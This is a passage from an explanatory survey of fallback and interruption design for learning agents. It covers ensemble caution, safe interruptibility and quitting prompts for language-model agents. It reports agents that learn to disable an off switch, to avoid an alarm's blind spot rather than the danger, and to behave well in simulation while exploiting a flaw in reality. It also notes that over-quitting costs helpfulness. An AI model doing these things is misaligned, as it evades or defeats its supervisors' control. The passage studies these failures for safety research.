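| Deep SVDD | About as good as random asking | Usually no better than low confidence |
| Switching network trained on the test tasks | Best by a wide margin | Much better than the best practical method in 10 |

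The trained switching network uses information that a designer normally lacks, so its results indicate what is possible in principle. They do suggest that the main weakness of the practical methods is their simplicity, since each compares a single number with a threshold. Raw observations improved the trained networks in 15 of the 19 environments. A designer who can collect some experience with the expert should therefore probably train the switching rule on the agent's observations as well as its confidence.

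The benchmark leaves out some of the drawbacks of relying on human help. Its experts are always available and never tired, and every request carries the same penalty. Danesh and colleagues also excluded environments where their rehearsal didn't resemble the test closely enough.

### Using disagreement between networks

Several networks trained on the same data may agree on familiar inputs but disagree on new ones. *Learning to Be Cautious* (2025) uses this disagreement to choose an action, without a separate threshold for unfamiliarity.

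In the first task, an agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 point for naming it correctly and nothing for a mistake. It can instead ask for help, which always earns 0.25 points. The researchers trained 2,000 networks to predict the reward for each action. In each of 100 rounds, the most cautious agent drew 20 of these networks at random and adjusted its policy to do better under the one that predicted the lowest reward.

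All 20 networks learn that asking for help earns a reward of 0.25 whatever the image shows. When the image is a boot, their predictions for the other ten actions differ. At least one network usually predicts a low reward for any given guess, so asking for help has the highest worst-case predicted reward.

The researchers tested the cautious agent on pictures of clothing and letters, which it had never seen. When it chose an action for one image at a time, it asked for help on 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters. An ordinary agent that relied on a single network asked for help on only about 2% and 1%. Most of the letters the cautious agent didn't ask about look like digits, such as "o" and "s".

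Caution reduced the agent's reward on familiar digits by less than 0.015 points per image, because the agent asked for help on fewer than 2% of them and each needless request lost 0.75 points. But when one policy had to cover all the new images, the agent asked for help on only 29% of the clothing and between 3% and 6% of the letters. The worst network for the whole collection may not be the worst for each image, so this version gives less protection on any single image.

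The networks also need enough data to learn that help is reliable. With slightly noisy rewards and only 1% of the training images, the agent showed no extra caution. With 10%, it was more cautious than with the full set. More experience of familiar tasks can therefore make an agent more or less likely to ask for help with unfamiliar ones.

In a variation of the task, help was sometimes unavailable. The cautious agents then stopped asking for it and chose guesses that risked smaller losses. In a simple driving task, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training but on the road in the test. The cautious agents slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, while the others almost always drove at full speed. Each space travelled earned 1 point, so driving at speed 1 instead of 3 gave up 2 points per step whenever the road was clear.

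These results make disagreement between networks look more promising than confidence in a single network, although none of these studies compared the two on the same tasks. The disagreement method also involves training thousands of networks. It assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state and is unsure only about rewards, whereas a robot on ice would be unsure about both.

### How the learning rule affects the response to a takeover

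An agent that continues to learn may change its behaviour because the default policy sometimes takes over. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to prevent an agent from learning to avoid or seek interruptions. It proves that Q-learning, a standard learning rule, already prevents this, and that another rule, Sarsa, does so after a simple change.

Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best action in the next state, even if a supervisor often prevents it from doing so. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually carries out there, so the supervisor's takeovers affect its estimates.

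Suppose a robot earns 10 points for crossing a room, but in half of its runs a supervisor stops it midway and it earns nothing. Before starting, the robot can give up 1 point to disable the stop button. With Sarsa, it learns that crossing normally is worth 5 points and disabling the button first is worth 9, so it disables the button. With Q-learning, crossing normally still appears to be worth 10 points, so the robot leaves the button alone and earns an average of 4 points less per run than it would by disabling it.

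This works only if the learning rule credits each result to the action the robot carried out. If the designer records "continue" whenever the robot proposed to continue, even when the supervisor stopped it, continuing appears to be worth only 5, and a robot using Q-learning would disable the button too.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any case where an agent's chosen action is changed before it is carried out. They tested four learning rules, including a version of Sarsa that draws a hypothetical next action from its own policy, and evolution strategies, which keep changes to a policy that raise its total reward.

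One test was a small grid with an off switch that the agent could disable. Another had a bottle of whisky, which gave a small reward but made the agent's later moves erratic. In a third, the agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and could exploit a flaw in either for extra reward. A supervisor ran the agent's policy in simulation first and aborted the real task if the agent exploited the flaw there. The last column gives the average reward implied by the payoffs and the agents' learned policies.

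| Learning rule | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Average reward in the third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Sarsa with an imagined next action | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Sarsa with the actual next action | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | 2.7 |

An agent that did the task as intended would have averaged a reward of 1.8. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept stopping it. The version of Sarsa that used the actual next action chose the simulation, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in simulation but exploited the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's behaviour is preferable despite its low reward, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

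The whisky test shows that an agent that ignores takeovers also fails to avoid damage that makes it lose control of its actions. The proofs cover agents that store a separate value for every state and action, so they do not guarantee the same behaviour in a large neural network.

### Relying on the default and avoiding the alarm

The way a designer records a takeover can also make the agent depend on it. Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe route worth 9 points or a shortcut past some stairs. The shortcut earns 10 points in 70% of runs. In the other 30%, the robot heads for the stairs, and the default takes over and completes the delivery for 8 points. If the learner gets credit for the default's result,

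value of the shortcut = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4.

The robot therefore takes the shortcut and needs rescuing in three runs out of ten. If the designer removes the default after training, the robot falls down the stairs in those runs. Keeping the default may not prevent every fall. If it fails in one takeover out of 100, the robot falls in 0.3% of runs and has a 95% chance of falling at least once in 1,000 runs. Recovery RL also gives the learner this credit, so it has the same weakness in principle.

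A penalty for each takeover can correct this. A penalty above 1.33 points makes the safe route more valuable than the shortcut. SAILR and the Atari experiments both penalized takeovers.

But an agent trained with a penalty can also learn to avoid the alarm instead of the danger. Suppose the robot loses 5 points for each takeover, and there is a third route, a dim passage where the alarm's camera doesn't work. The robot earns 9.3 points on this route, except in the 1% of runs in which it falls and earns nothing.

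| Route | Value without a penalty | Value with a 5-point penalty | Takeovers per 100 runs | Falls per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, with a reliable default | 9.4 | 7.9 | 30 | 0 |
| Dim passage | 9.2 | 9.2 | 0 | 1 |

The robot takes the shortcut when there is no penalty, and the default prevents every fall. Adding the penalty makes the robot choose the dim passage, where it falls once in 100 runs. A larger penalty would make no difference, because the alarm never sounds there. The designer could make the safe route best by subtracting more than 21 points for each fall, but a robot that learns only from experience would have to fall before this affected its choice. Blocking any route that the alarm doesn't cover is safer, and here it would reduce the robot's reward by only 0.2 points per run.

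### Language-model agents that stop or ask

With a language model, a designer can add a fallback by describing it in the instructions. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models, counting one model twice, with and without extended reasoning. The 144 tasks involved tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks, all simulated by another language model. The requests were harmless but left out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

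The researchers compared a standard prompt with two others. In one, they told the agent only that it could quit. In the other, they told it that it must quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action or lacked the information to act safely, but not if it could safely find out more first. A language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

Allowing the agents to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17 points, while the detailed instruction raised it by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. In the Bitcoin example, an agent that was merely allowed to quit noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway, a tendency Bonagiri and colleagues call a "compulsion to act". The table compares the standard prompt with the detailed instruction for six of the models.

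| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Share of tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The average loss of helpfulness was small, but it varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 27% of its helpfulness score, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained slightly. Newer models may need the detailed instruction less. With the standard prompt, GPT-5 was safer than all but two of the other models were with the detailed instruction.

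The test probably understates how much quitting reduces usefulness in ordinary work. Every task had a missing detail and a simulator designed to make mistakes likely, so quitting was often the right choice. An agent that quits before doing anything risky also gets the full 3 points for safety. A fuller test would include clear, harmless requests and count how often the agent abandoned them.

Quitting is also a crude fallback when the agent could finish the task by asking a short question. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, describes research that moves from abstaining, to diagnosing the cause of the uncertainty, to asking questions that reduce it. Abstaining is safe but can make an agent less helpful, while asking good questions is harder to implement.

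Some agents already stop regularly to ask for clarification. The AI company Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, its programming agent, Claude Code, does this more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. The comparison covers 500,000 interactive sessions, according to MarketNews, which reproduces Anthropic's figures. Claude Code also asks about twice as many questions on complex tasks as on simple ones, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls*. These counts don't measure whether the agent asks at the right moments or whether asking prevents any harm.

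The timing of Claude Code's questions matters more as people supervise it less closely. New users let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, so they still supervise it, but they usually step in after it has started to act.
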